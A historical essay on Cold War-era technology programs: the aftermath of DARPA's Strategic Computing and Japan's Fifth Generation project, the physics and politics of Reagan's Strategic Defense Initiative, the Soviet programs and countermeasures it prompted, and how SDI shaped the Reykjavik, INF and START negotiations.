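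The other programs had mixed results too. MCC's most ambitious project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense by having people write down everyday facts and rules, and was still unfinished when it left MCC in the mid-1990s. Alvey trained researchers and got British universities and companies working together, but did not make Britain's computer industry competitive. In 1990, the year Alvey ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker. ESPRIT helped pay for a European parallel computer and continued into the late 1990s, but European companies remained behind their American and Japanese competitors.

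### False alarm or useful pretext

The American spending was largely unnecessary as a defense against Japan. The Japanese project failed for its own technical and commercial reasons, not because of anything DARPA or MCC did. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but Roland and Shiman give part of the credit to chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry.

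Some of the money might also have been better spent elsewhere. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, warned in a 1984 Pentagon study that the program risked "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended supporting small, powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. He proved right about the hardware. A later version of Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving test vehicle took to the road with a commercial laptop that had nothing to do with Strategic Computing.

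But much of the program was not really a response to Japan. Kahn suggested it to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese plans were becoming public, because he thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left computer research underfunded. His first written proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan. In the draft of May 1983, the rival was the Soviet Union instead, but the main research areas were still chips, computer architecture and AI. That spring Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which shared some of the program's computing aims. Because the main research areas stayed the same when the rival changed, competition with either country was probably not the main reason for the program.

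American AI researchers had a strong incentive to find such reasons. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes the field's growth largely to public money, and says most of the federal share came from DARPA and other defense agencies. But some researchers were sincerely alarmed, and one MIT laboratory director wrote to the heads of computer companies as soon as he learned of the Japanese plan. Nobody can say whether Congress would have paid without the Japanese scare. Reagan was increasing military research anyway, so Kahn might have got at least part of his money.

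On balance, the Japanese project helped DARPA justify research that was mostly worth funding. The May 1983 draft assigned only $130.5 million of the first phase's $689 million to military applications. Most of the rest was for chips, computers and software that had other uses, along with equipment and training for researchers. The case that DARPA was responding to a false alarm is stronger for the military applications. Cooper had insisted on including them, with target dates, because he did not think Congress would pay for open-ended research. Kahn objected that nobody could predict what such research would produce, and he was right about the vehicle. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the goals were premature, in which case better management would not have saved them.

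The pretext also gave DARPA little reason to publicize what it had learned, because it had promised intelligent machines and failed to build them. DARPA let the program lapse quietly in June 1993, and Congress never demanded a full account of the billion dollars. Wiesner's panel had behaved better in 1963, when it dismissed a scare that could have brought money to its members' own fields. In both cases, the people best able to judge a rival's computing program stood to gain from an alarming answer. Officials therefore had good reason to ask for a second opinion, but not to ignore the experts. McCarthy would also have gained from the alarm, and he still thought it overdone.

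### How far the comparison carries to AI now

Japan was an American ally, and its aims were mainly commercial. If the Fifth Generation had succeeded, American companies would have lost sales, but they could also have read the results in research journals and perhaps bought the machines. The United States could therefore tolerate overestimating or underestimating such a program. A similar mistake about China would be much more dangerous, because China is a military rival whose success in AI could affect the balance of power.

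Few people feared, either, that the Japanese would lose control of what they built. The worries about control concerned the American response, in which a commercial challenge from an ally had become a reason to develop military AI. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that Strategic Computing would lead to weapons that made life-and-death decisions on their own, using software too unreliable for the task.

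The Fifth Generation is also weak evidence about whether ambitious AI programs fail. Computers now hold conversations, translate between languages and reason through difficult problems, much as Fuchi's project intended. They do so mainly with neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than with rules written by people. DARPA took an interest in neural networks in the late 1980s, but they fell out of favor there before Strategic Computing ended. The Japanese chose the wrong method and were about three decades too early. An observer in 1992 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that their goals were impossible.

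## 1983 to 1987: the Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet military response

In March 1983, while DARPA was planning Strategic Computing, President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Soviet scientists soon concluded that the most advanced weapons in his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were many years away. The Soviet government nevertheless approved a similar, sprawling program in 1985, then lost interest in most of it and planned cheap countermeasures instead.

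### Layers, beams and small interceptors

A long-range missile's flight has four stages, and SDI's planners hoped to attack it in all of them.

- Boost: the engines burn for a few minutes. The missile is easy to see, and all its warheads are still in one place.
- Post-boost: the missile's upper platform releases its warheads and decoys one after another.
- Midcourse: warheads and decoys coast through space together. With no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path.
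- Terminal: the warheads reenter the atmosphere, which strips away the light decoys but leaves the defender very little time.

If 10,000 warheads were launched and each of three defensive layers destroyed 80 percent of those that reached it, 80 would get through, still enough to wreck a country. If the boost layer failed completely, 400 would get through, and the other layers would also have to cope with all the decoys. A defense of the whole country therefore depended heavily on the boost phase, when one hit could destroy as many as ten warheads.

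To reach a rising missile from thousands of kilometers away in so little time, SDI's planners looked to lasers and particle beams, which are streams of atoms or electrons moving at close to the speed of light. They also studied small rockets that would collide with their targets. These rockets seemed less futuristic and later became the center of the program under the name "brilliant pebbles".

*The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* (Lambeth and Lewis, 1988), a RAND study, reports that the Reagan administration planned to spend $26 billion on research over five years. *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985), Reagan's secret directive on how officials should describe the program, said that the first decisions on development could come in the early 1990s and that it was too early to speculate about which defenses might prove feasible. Soviet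 analysts were therefore trying to assess a system before the United States had chosen what to build.

### What the physicists found

American physicists disagreed so sharply about beam weapons that their professional association, the American Physical Society, set up a panel to study them. The panel included scientists from both weapons laboratories and universities. Its main conclusion, published in April 1987, was that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*).

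| Weapon | What researchers had achieved | What missile defense required |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser, powered by a chemical reaction | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more |
| Iodine laser, also chemical | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more |
| Excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times more |
| Free-electron laser, at infrared wavelengths that pass through air | Peaks of about 1 megawatt | Peaks 100,000 to 1 million times higher |
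| X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion | A working demonstration | Proof that it could be militarily useful |
| Beam of neutral atoms | Accelerators with enough current | About 100 times the voltage and running time |
| Electron beam, guided along a channel made by a laser | 95 meters | More than 1,000 kilometers |

The largest lasers would also have to stay on the ground and bounce their beams off mirrors in orbit. To correct for turbulence in the air, each would need a mirror with more than 10,000 small motors to adjust its shape, and researchers had only got mirrors with fewer than 100 to work. A ground laser would also need clear skies. The panel calculated that five sites with independent weather would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one was usable. That implies clouds over each site nearly a third of the time, so the United States would have to build a complete laser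 installation at all five sites to be reasonably sure that it could use one.

The panel found too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and estimated that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to find out. It was more pessimistic about the contest between the two sides. While the Americans worked on their defense, the Soviets could develop decoys, redesign their missiles and prepare to attack the satellites, and most of that would require smaller technical advances than the defense would.

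Supporters of SDI objected that the panel had misjudged the pace of research. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* called the report basically good physics as far as it went, but argued that some of the technologies were improving much faster than the physicists assumed. A better objection was that the panel studied beam weapons while SDI's managers were shifting their short-term plans to collision weapons, leaving beams mainly to pick out decoys. George Pake, who led the review of the report, noted this shift in a letter quoted in *Physics Today*. But the shift also suggests that the managers did not expect beam weapons to be ready soon. According to Podvig (2013), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, SDI had not produced anything resembling a workable defense thirty years after Reagan's speech.

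### Nitze's tests

Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 in 1950, was by now Reagan's adviser on arms control. In a speech in February 1985 he proposed that the United States deploy a missile defense only if it was effective, could survive an attack, and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defense cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it. Reagan adopted the survival and cost tests in a directive that May.

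The survival test addressed the danger that, in a crisis, Soviet leaders would have a reason to fire early if a few shots could disable the defense. The cost test was about arms races. Suppose the Soviets could add a warhead for $10 million and the Americans had to spend $15 million to stop it. The Soviets could then add 1,000 warheads for $10 billion, and the Americans would have to spend $15 billion to remain as safe as before. McNamara had used much the same reasoning against missile defense in the 1960s.

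According to Costlow's *A Curious Criterion* (2022), Nitze later wrote that American technology could not meet the cost test at the time, but that an unexpected breakthrough might have given American negotiators leverage. Some supporters of SDI suspected that he wanted to stop the program. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, said that Nitze's tests "were put in to kill" it. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, also quotes General William Burns, who had worked for Nitze and thought the tests were meant only to prevent a hasty deployment. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's department wanted to deploy early, in phases. A memo to Reagan, since published by the State Department, warned that the Defense Department's draft order would replace the tests with a much looser requirement that each deployment be an integral part of the whole system.

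Costlow argues that the cost test is unfair because nobody applies it to other weapons. The United States paid about $13 billion for an aircraft carrier that an enemy could sink with a far cheaper weapon. He also argues that nobody would regret stopping ten North Korean warheads, even if the interceptors cost more than the missiles. He is right about small attackers, which cannot afford many more missiles. But the Soviet Union could afford them, so an American defense that failed the cost test would probably not have protected the United States for long.

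### The Velikhov commission and the programs of July 1985

The best evidence on the Soviet response comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the defense industry. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to show that Soviet officials denounced Reagan's speech immediately but were slow to act. The government's Military Industrial Commission planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned SDI.

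The commission appointed a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet engineers had good reason to think the task was hard, since they had abandoned their own large missile-defense laser program, Terra-3, in 1978. They could not know from this whether the Americans would do better, but the group's forecast turned out to be right.

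Velikhov also helped lead a public study by Soviet scientists, which almost certainly reached similar conclusions. These scientists worked closely with American colleagues, so Soviet and American physicists did not reach their later agreement entirely independently.

The defense industry still proposed a large response in kind. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two huge collections of projects, called D-20 and SK-1000. Two programs of countermeasures followed in 1987.

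| Program | Ministry in charge | Purpose | Main projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 (1985) | Radio Industry | Missile defense from the ground | The Moscow defense system and its successors, short-range defenses for missile silos |
| SK-1000 (1985) | General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft | Missile defense from space, attacks on satellites | Skif laser satellite, Kaskad orbiting interceptors, Kamin space mines, Naryad-V anti-satellite rocket |
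| Protivodeystviye, or "counteraction" (1987) | General Machine Building | Getting missiles past a defense | Faster-burning engines, decoys, gliding warheads |
| Kontseptsiya-R, or "concept R" (1987) | Radio Industry | Attacks on satellites | Kontakt missile launched from a fighter, IS-MU interceptor, satellite interceptor for the Moscow system |

The decision of July 1985 reflected less alarm than it appears to. It did not require anyone to deploy a defense, and its stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed one. Many of the projects also predated SDI. The government had first approved the new Moscow system in 1978, and work on Skif and Kaskad had begun in 1976. The SK-1000 program even included the Mir space station, the Buran shuttle and nearly every other Soviet launcher and satellite. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled these projects together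 to get more reliable funding.

The Kontakt missile had little to do with SDI. The Soviets approved it in November 1984, two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon, and its designers justified it with the usual argument that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had.

Soviet leaders who worried that missile defenses would be destabilizing had no alternative plan to offer in 1985. U.S. officials were then openly discussing whether to stop observing the SALT II limits on nuclear forces, so restraint must have looked unpromising. Velikhov's findings did not settle the matter, because the experts who doubted beam weapons had also recommended more research on them, and the industry could cite that recommendation in support of its work.

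### The Skif-DM satellite

Skif was meant to be a laser satellite that could attack other satellites. By 1984 it still had no suitable laser, so its managers decided to launch a demonstration version first, with a laser borrowed from an aircraft program. The July 1985 decision brought the first flight forward to 1986. No laser weapon could be ready by then, so the industry agreed to launch what was essentially a mockup, called Skif-DM. It would show that Soviet factories could build large military spacecraft, and it would give the new Energia rocket a payload.

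When the schedule slipped to 1987, the engineers added real equipment. Skif-DM would release targets and track them with a radar and a weak laser. It would also test an exhaust system designed to let a powerful gas laser fire without pushing the satellite off course. The finished spacecraft was 37 meters long and weighed 80 tons.

By then Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, was trying to persuade the United States to keep weapons tests out of space, including at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. A Soviet laser satellite would have undermined that effort. In February 1987 officials canceled the target experiments and the exhaust test, and the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved the launch only at the last moment.

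Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but Skif-DM never reached orbit. Podvig blames a software error in its guidance system. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, blames a faulty sensor and says the spacecraft fired its engines while upside down and fell into the South Pacific. The failure may have saved Gorbachev some embarrassment. By September, work on the next Skif had stopped.

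Enthusiasm for the ground-based defenses faded at about the same time. Engineers could not meet the military's performance requirements for them, and the Moscow system had a much smaller role in new estimates from 1987 than in the optimistic ones from 1985.

### Cheap ways around a shield

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry how to defeat an American missile defense, including the parts in space. Their proposals reached the Defense Council in July 1987. Most used technology that Soviet engineers already had, and some had been under study since 1984 or earlier.

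Protivodeystviye would have made missiles harder to shoot down. Faster-burning engines would shorten the boost phase, giving the defense less time. Spinning a missile would stop a laser from heating one spot. Because a missile's circumference is about three times its width, the laser would need to deliver at least three times as much energy. Engineers also studied fitting a large missile with five to ten separate second stages, so that it would split into several targets soon after launch, and calculated that it would lose little of its payload.

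Kontseptsiya-R would have shot down the defense's satellites. Soviet estimates put its cost at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The second comparison is misleading because SK-1000 included Buran, Mir and much else. The estimates do not cover Protivodeystviye, although Podvig's 2013 article applies the 5 percent figure to countermeasures in general. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable.

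Lambeth and Lewis reached a similar conclusion from the American side. They estimated that countering orbiting interceptors would cost the equivalent of about $12 billion over two decades, and that copying SDI would cost at least ten times as much. Five years of SDI research alone was to cost more than twice as much as the countermeasures. SDI would have failed Nitze's cost test badly on these figures.

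The Soviets did not put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They had drawn them up for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. They could wait because their next generation of missiles was due in the mid-1990s, several years before Velikhov's group expected even prototype beam weapons. The countermeasures were a sensible hedge, and the Soviets could have prepared them two years earlier without first approving D-20 or SK-1000. Approving those programs probably did little damage to the Soviet economy, because most of the new projects never got past planning.

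### Why Moscow took SDI so seriously

Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later joked that "if Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Soviet scientists had pointed out early on that spinning missiles, fast engines and decoys could probably defeat SDI. Gorbachev wondered aloud in March 1986 whether his government should be so afraid of it.

The Soviet Union responded to SDI partly because many people in its defense industry wanted to believe in the program, or at least to be paid to match it. Designers at the Energia bureau had already been drawing battle stations armed with lasers and rockets, and they could now cite SDI to justify them. Podvig argues that Gorbachev pressed Washington to limit SDI partly because he could not restrain the Soviet arms industry while the program continued.

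The Soviets also had reason to fear that an American defense nobody would trust against a full attack could still make striking first more attractive. A defense that could stop 500 warheads would hardly matter against 10,000, but if an American surprise attack had left the Soviets with only 600, it would cut their retaliation to 100. American intelligence analysts worried about Soviet defenses for the same reason. In his directive of May 1985, Reagan warned that Soviet defenses would be especially useful after a Soviet first strike, yet told officials to describe American ones as defenses that "threaten no one".

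Soviet officials also did not fully trust their own scientists' doubts about SDI. The United States had surprised them before, with inventions from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile. SDI also threatened Soviet prestige. Lambeth and Lewis point out that the Soviet Union owed its superpower status largely to the missiles that Reagan hoped to make "impotent and obsolete".

Soviet officials had many reasons to oppose SDI, and most of them applied whether or not it would work. Lambeth and Lewis took the intensity of Soviet opposition as strong evidence that Moscow expected SDI to work well. This was a natural guess in 1988, but Kataev's papers show that it was a poor one.

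### Lasers aimed at the ground

Instead of SDI's official name, Soviet diplomats usually used the term "space-strike weapons", which the Soviet military had chosen to cover weapons that could hit ground targets as well as missiles in flight. Westwick argues that the term expressed a real fear as well as serving as propaganda, and that historians have almost entirely overlooked this fear. A laser that could destroy a rising missile might also set fire to a city with almost no warning. In a letter to Reagan in June 1985, Gorbachev described SDI as a new offensive weapon that could carry out a disarming strike "practically instantly".

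A few Americans had also noticed that SDI lasers might be able to attack targets on the ground. Two analysts at a California think tank, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that a laser system powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes. The State Department asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and three physicists from the Academy gave a briefing in March 1986. They thought lasers would be an inefficient way to start fires and useless against missile silos. They said lasers might damage aircraft or submarines in port, or blind people over large areas, but nuclear missiles would do nearly any military job better. Secretary of State George Shultz had suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI, but the physicists saw no need for such limits. At Reykjavik, Reagan told Gorbachev that SDI was not meant for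 attacking the ground and that nothing was more effective for that than ballistic missiles.

The physics mostly supported Washington's position. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, a beam of neutral atoms would not work below an altitude of about 120 kilometers, and an X-ray laser would not work below about 80. The atmosphere would also absorb much of the light from a hydrogen fluoride laser, one of the designs closest to the power required. But some other lasers could have reached the ground in clear weather.

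Americans wrongly assumed that because attacking ground targets from space made little sense to them, it would make little sense to the Soviets. This was mirror-imaging, and the Soviets may have done the same. The Energia bureau had designed a battle station for attacking targets on the ground, and SK-1000 included research on space-strike weapons. Officers who knew of these plans could easily have suspected the Americans of having similar ones. A decade earlier, Soviet analysts had likewise concluded that the Space Shuttle was for bombing Moscow.

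It is hard to tell how much this fear influenced Soviet policy. Westwick's evidence comes largely from letters, negotiating positions and published reports, all of which also served Soviet diplomacy, and Podvig's account of the internal papers hardly mentions the fear. But Gorbachev raised it with Reagan repeatedly, in private and in public, and at least some senior officers seem to have believed it. The United States could have taken the worry seriously without giving up much. Westwick suggests that Washington could have offered to clarify whether beam weapons came under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Brilliant Pebbles interceptors that later replaced beams in American plans could not attack the ground.

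### Soviet projects that outlived SDI

Three of the Soviet projects reached flight tests by 1990, and none of them used beams. The Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the IS-MU anti-satellite system, but it entered service in April 1991. Russia retired it in 1993. Designers tested the Naryad-V interceptor in November 1990 and later turned its upper stage into a booster for launching satellites.

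The longest-lived Soviet response was Albatros, a project begun in February 1987 to build a missile whose warhead would glide through the upper atmosphere to avoid detection and interception. The government canceled the missile in 1989, but a successor project produced the Topol-M, which Russia began to deploy in 1997. Russia tested the glider again in 2004, two years after the United States had left the ABM Treaty, and presented it as an answer to new American defenses. It entered service in 2019 as Avangard. SDI gave Soviet designers an argument for new missiles, although its American advocates had hoped it would discourage the Soviets from investing in them.

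### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that, like the Strategic Defense Initiative, calls for interceptors in space. In a joint statement on 8 May, Russia and China called it "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first (Liang, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, 2025). The day after Trump presented the plan at the White House that month, a Chinese spokesperson said it would put weapons in space and violate the principle that space is for peaceful use. Air University (2025), part of the US Air Force, points out that the joint statement left out Russia's and China's own work on space weapons. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* likewise calls the Russian position hypocritical, because Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

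China and Russia repeated their criticism of Golden Dome in May 2026, three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired. By then the plan was priced at $175 billion, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026). In the United States, Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) calls the plan close to unaffordable and warns that it could start an arms race without giving the protection it promises.

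Russian and Chinese protests are weak evidence that either government expects Golden Dome to work. In the 1980s, Soviet officials kept protesting against SDI after their own experts had found cheap ways to defeat it. Costlow noted in 2022 that many senior Russians already claimed their missiles could get through American defenses.

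## 1985 to 1991: the Strategic Defense Initiative in arms control talks

By 1987 the Soviet Union had plans for defeating the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) cheaply, but its negotiators had spent about two years demanding that the United States limit the program. Neither government knew how to build the missile defense, yet their dispute over it prevented an agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986.

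### Geneva and Reykjavik

The Soviets walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and agreed a year later to return. Some accounts credit SDI with bringing them back, because they insisted that the new talks cover space weapons. Podvig finds no support for this in the Soviet documents. Soviet negotiators returned with much the same positions as in 1983, and military planners did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. Moscow insisted on linking space weapons to missile cuts because it believed that neither country could cut its missiles while the other was free to build defenses against those that remained.

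Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva in November 1985. Reagan proposed halving both nuclear arsenals but would not give up SDI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018). He offered to share it instead, which his own arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, thought was "wacko". Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share dairy equipment. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roald Sagdeev, 1987*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the Soviet space scientist said Reagan might be sincere. But he had heard American experts call sharing SDI unrealistic because it was hard to separate from other military technology.

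Gorbachev also argued, correctly, that the West would be terrified if the Soviet Union built such a shield. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had said in 1983 that he could imagine nothing more destabilizing than a reliable Soviet defense.

American officials expected little from the next meeting, at Reykjavik. Their briefing papers, which the National Security Archive (2006) published along with Soviet records, show that they hoped at best for a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet 6,400. Gorbachev arrived with a proposal to halve all strategic weapons, remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and bind both countries to the ABM Treaty for ten years. By the final session on 12 October, the two sides' texts were very close. The table follows the American record, the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session*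 (1986).

| Issue | Last American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Work on missile defenses | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits | No tests of space-based components in space; research and tests in laboratories only |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
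| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, including bombers |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defenses unless both agree otherwise | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both |

The leaders decided surprisingly quickly which weapons to abolish. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it." But the talks failed because the two leaders could not agree on whether to confine SDI testing to the laboratory.

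Reagan complained that Gorbachev was turning down a historic agreement over one word. The word mattered because the two governments read the ABM Treaty differently. The "broad" American reading allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defenses that used new technology, but not to deploy them. The Soviets held that the treaty banned such tests, and Pravda cited an American report of January 1983 to argue that Washington had once agreed. A promise to do only what the treaty permitted would therefore not have settled the dispute.

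### What the two leaders believed

Reagan thought of SDI as insurance in case a madman built nuclear missiles after the superpowers had destroyed theirs. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. He was not consistent about whether it would work. In 1984 he admitted in a letter that he had no idea what such a defense would look like, but he also claimed that scientists thought one could be ready to deploy within a few years. At Reykjavik he told Gorbachev that the United States might never build it, perhaps because of the cost. He still would not accept the laboratory limit, partly because he had promised voters not to give up SDI and expected conservatives to attack him if he did.

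Gorbachev had heard his scientists' doubts about SDI, but other briefings were much more alarming. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later studied the Soviet side and describes these briefings in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. According to him, Gorbachev heard that Soviet research on space-based defenses was four or five years behind America's, and that the Americans thought a defense with several layers should let through no more than 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. With three layers, each would have to stop 90 percent of the missiles that reached it. American engineers could not build even one such layer at the time.

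Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had believed the United States already had successful SDI technology. That is probably an overstatement, given the doubts Gorbachev had voiced seven months before Reykjavik. But Gorbachev did tell Reagan that space-based defenses would allow the United States to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, and that he could not go home having agreed to let the Americans test those defenses.

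Gorbachev had trouble restraining his own arms industry, which also gave him a reason to want limits, whether or not SDI would work. Yonas recounts that Gorbachev announced at the Baikonur launch site in May 1987 that Energia and Skif-DM would not fly. Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the space industry, briefed him that evening, and Gorbachev let the launch go ahead the next day. His stubbornness at Reykjavik therefore reflects more than his faith in American technology.

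Reagan and Gorbachev both overrated SDI. They wanted deep nuclear cuts but gave them up at Reykjavik in 1986 because they disagreed about testing a defense that had no settled design.

### What the laboratory limit would have cost

The limit would probably have done little to hold back the American program, at least on beam weapons. Yonas thinks that SDI could have continued in the laboratory for many years without disruption, and that there was plenty of room to argue about what counted as a laboratory. Gorbachev asked for a ten-year limit, and the American Physical Society's panel thought researchers would need at least that long just to assess beam weapons.

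The limit would have mattered more for orbiting interceptors that collide with missiles, which engineers might have wanted to test in space within that time. It need not have stopped work on ground-launched interceptors, because the written Soviet proposal would have banned only space tests of space-based components. Opponents of the limit also predicted that Congress would refuse to fund a program confined to the laboratory. Yonas answers that Congress tended to give the weapons laboratories more money when treaties restricted nuclear testing. He is writing with hindsight, but few people knew better what SDI's engineers were ready to test in 1986.

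The Soviets soon hinted that they could be flexible, and CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* (1986) collected the hints. The chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said Moscow would accept the stricter of the two American readings of the treaty, which ruled out testing prototype weapons in space. Sagdeev suggested that a manned space station could count as a laboratory. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow tests on the ground and in the air but not in space. The National Security Archive describes this as largely accepting Reagan's formula, which somewhat overstates the shift, because Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space.

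By then Washington was backing away from the summit's proposals, and the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. He had refused to trade away the freedom to test defenses in space, but Congress was unwilling to let him use it. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned him that Congress would cut SDI's funding deeply if he relied on the broad reading to conduct such tests.

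A laboratory clause would probably not have led to a world without nuclear weapons. The American military objected even to abolishing ballistic missiles, because it would need large increases in conventional forces to replace them. In November Reagan signed a directive that left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The more realistic agreement lost at Reykjavik was the 50 percent cut in strategic arms, which both leaders had accepted.

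### Separating SDI from the missile treaties

Soviet leaders dropped linkage in two steps. In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, was still telling American visitors that Moscow wanted a single package covering intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms and missile defense, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). On 26 February the Politburo decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and Gorbachev announced the change before the end of the month.

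Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It eliminated about 2,700 missiles and did not limit SDI. When Reagan said at the summit that he intended to deploy a defense, Gorbachev replied that he thought it would waste money and would not work, but Reagan should go ahead if he wanted to.

This was only a partial change of mind. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Gorbachev still argued that SDI could lead to weapons that attacked the ground from space. Westwick shows that the Soviets kept linking SDI to strategic arms until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the demand around the time of a meeting with the Americans in Wyoming. The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991.

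### Why the Soviets gave up linkage

The best-known explanation credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. At a scientists' forum in Moscow on 14–16 February 1987, Sakharov argued that SDI would never be militarily significant and that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on it. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who helped organize the forum, passed on this advice in a speech to Gorbachev at the Kremlin. Gorbachev wrote later in 1987 that talking to people at the forum had led him to raise the question with the Politburo (von Hippel 2017, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*).

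The timing fits, but Westwick calls the story mythology, and the record of the Politburo meeting mostly supports him. Nobody in the notes (National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*) mentions Sakharov or says that SDI will fail. Gorbachev even objects at one point that Moscow needs its SS-20s, the missiles it had aimed at Europe, "to delay the deployment of SDI". The speakers were mainly concerned with public opinion. The Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing after an 18-month pause, and they wanted to offset the damage. They also wanted Western Europe to agree to the removal of the American Pershing missiles. The day before, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had sent him a memo that gave European and American opinion as the reason to hold separate talks.

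Gorbachev also did less than Sakharov had recommended. Sakharov's argument applied to strategic arms at least as much as to intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets kept linking strategic arms cuts to limits on SDI for two more years. Sakharov may have made it easier to defend dropping the link for intermediate-range missiles, but if he had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was harmless, Gorbachev would probably have dropped both links at the same time.

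Podvig gives more weight to Soviet confidence in countermeasures. Gorbachev said that a system to counter SDI would cost a tenth as much as SDI. But the detailed countermeasure programs reached the Defense Council only in July 1987, five months after the Politburo's February decision, so they explain that decision less well than they explain Gorbachev's relaxed answer to Reagan in December.

Westwick emphasizes Gorbachev's growing power. The Central Committee elected in 1986 had only a slender majority for reform, and Gorbachev could act more freely after he removed much of the Defense Ministry's leadership in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988. This explanation fits the second step well, because Shevardnadze gave up linkage for strategic arms without the approval of the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the other officials who usually settled arms control policy. It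 does not fit the first step. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, was the first to suggest taking the SS-20s out of the package at the February meeting, even though Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, places him among those who had wanted to concentrate on SDI when Gorbachev came to power. The conservative Yegor Ligachev pressed the point hardest.

By 1989 SDI was also in decline. The program was moving from beams to small interceptors, and Congress was cutting its budget. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later found that the lasers had fallen behind. SDI's managers planned in 1984 to spend $1.7 billion on ground-based lasers and $1.1 billion on space-based chemical ones. By 1993 they had allocated about three-quarters of that total and still needed more time and money.

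European politics therefore best explains why the Soviets stopped making the INF Treaty conditional on limits to SDI. Gorbachev's stronger position and SDI's decline best explain why they dropped the same condition for START. Soviet confidence in countermeasures to SDI made both decisions safer.

### Whether SDI won the Cold War

Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, sorts the debate into three schools. One holds that SDI was a main cause of the Cold War's end, a second that it prolonged the conflict by obstructing negotiations, and a third that it helped end the war but was a secondary cause.

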